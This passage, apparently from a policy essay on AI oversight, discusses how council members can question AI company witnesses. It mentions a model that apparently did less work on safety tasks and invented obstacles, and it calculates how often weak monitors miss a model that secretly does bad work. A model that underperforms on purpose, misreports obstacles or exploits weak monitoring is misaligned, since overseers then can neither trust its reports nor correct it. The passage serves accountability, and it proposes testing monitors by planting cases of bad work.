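Before OpenAI made that comparison, one of its witnesses could have sincerely told a council that the model worked as hard on safety as on anything else. The answer would have passed the four-part check. An opposing expert with every document the company had might also have missed the problem, because OpenAI had not yet made the comparison that revealed it. Legal duties to report incidents have the same limit. Under SB 53, the 15 days to report an incident start only when the developer discovers it.

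An overseer might still have gotten a warning. If staff noticed the invented obstacles some time before anyone measured the gap, asking the witness what employees had recently found strange could have revealed this, provided the witness had talked to them.

A council member could also ask how the company would know if it had a problem. "We have seen no sign of this" means little if the company's monitoring is poor. Suppose a model secretly does bad work 20 times, and the monitors have a 5% chance of catching it each time. The chance that they catch none is about 36% (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). If they had a 50% chance each time, the chance of catching none would be about one in a million. So if a company says it has found nothing, she can ask how many cases of deliberately bad work it has planted to test its monitors, and how many the monitors caught.
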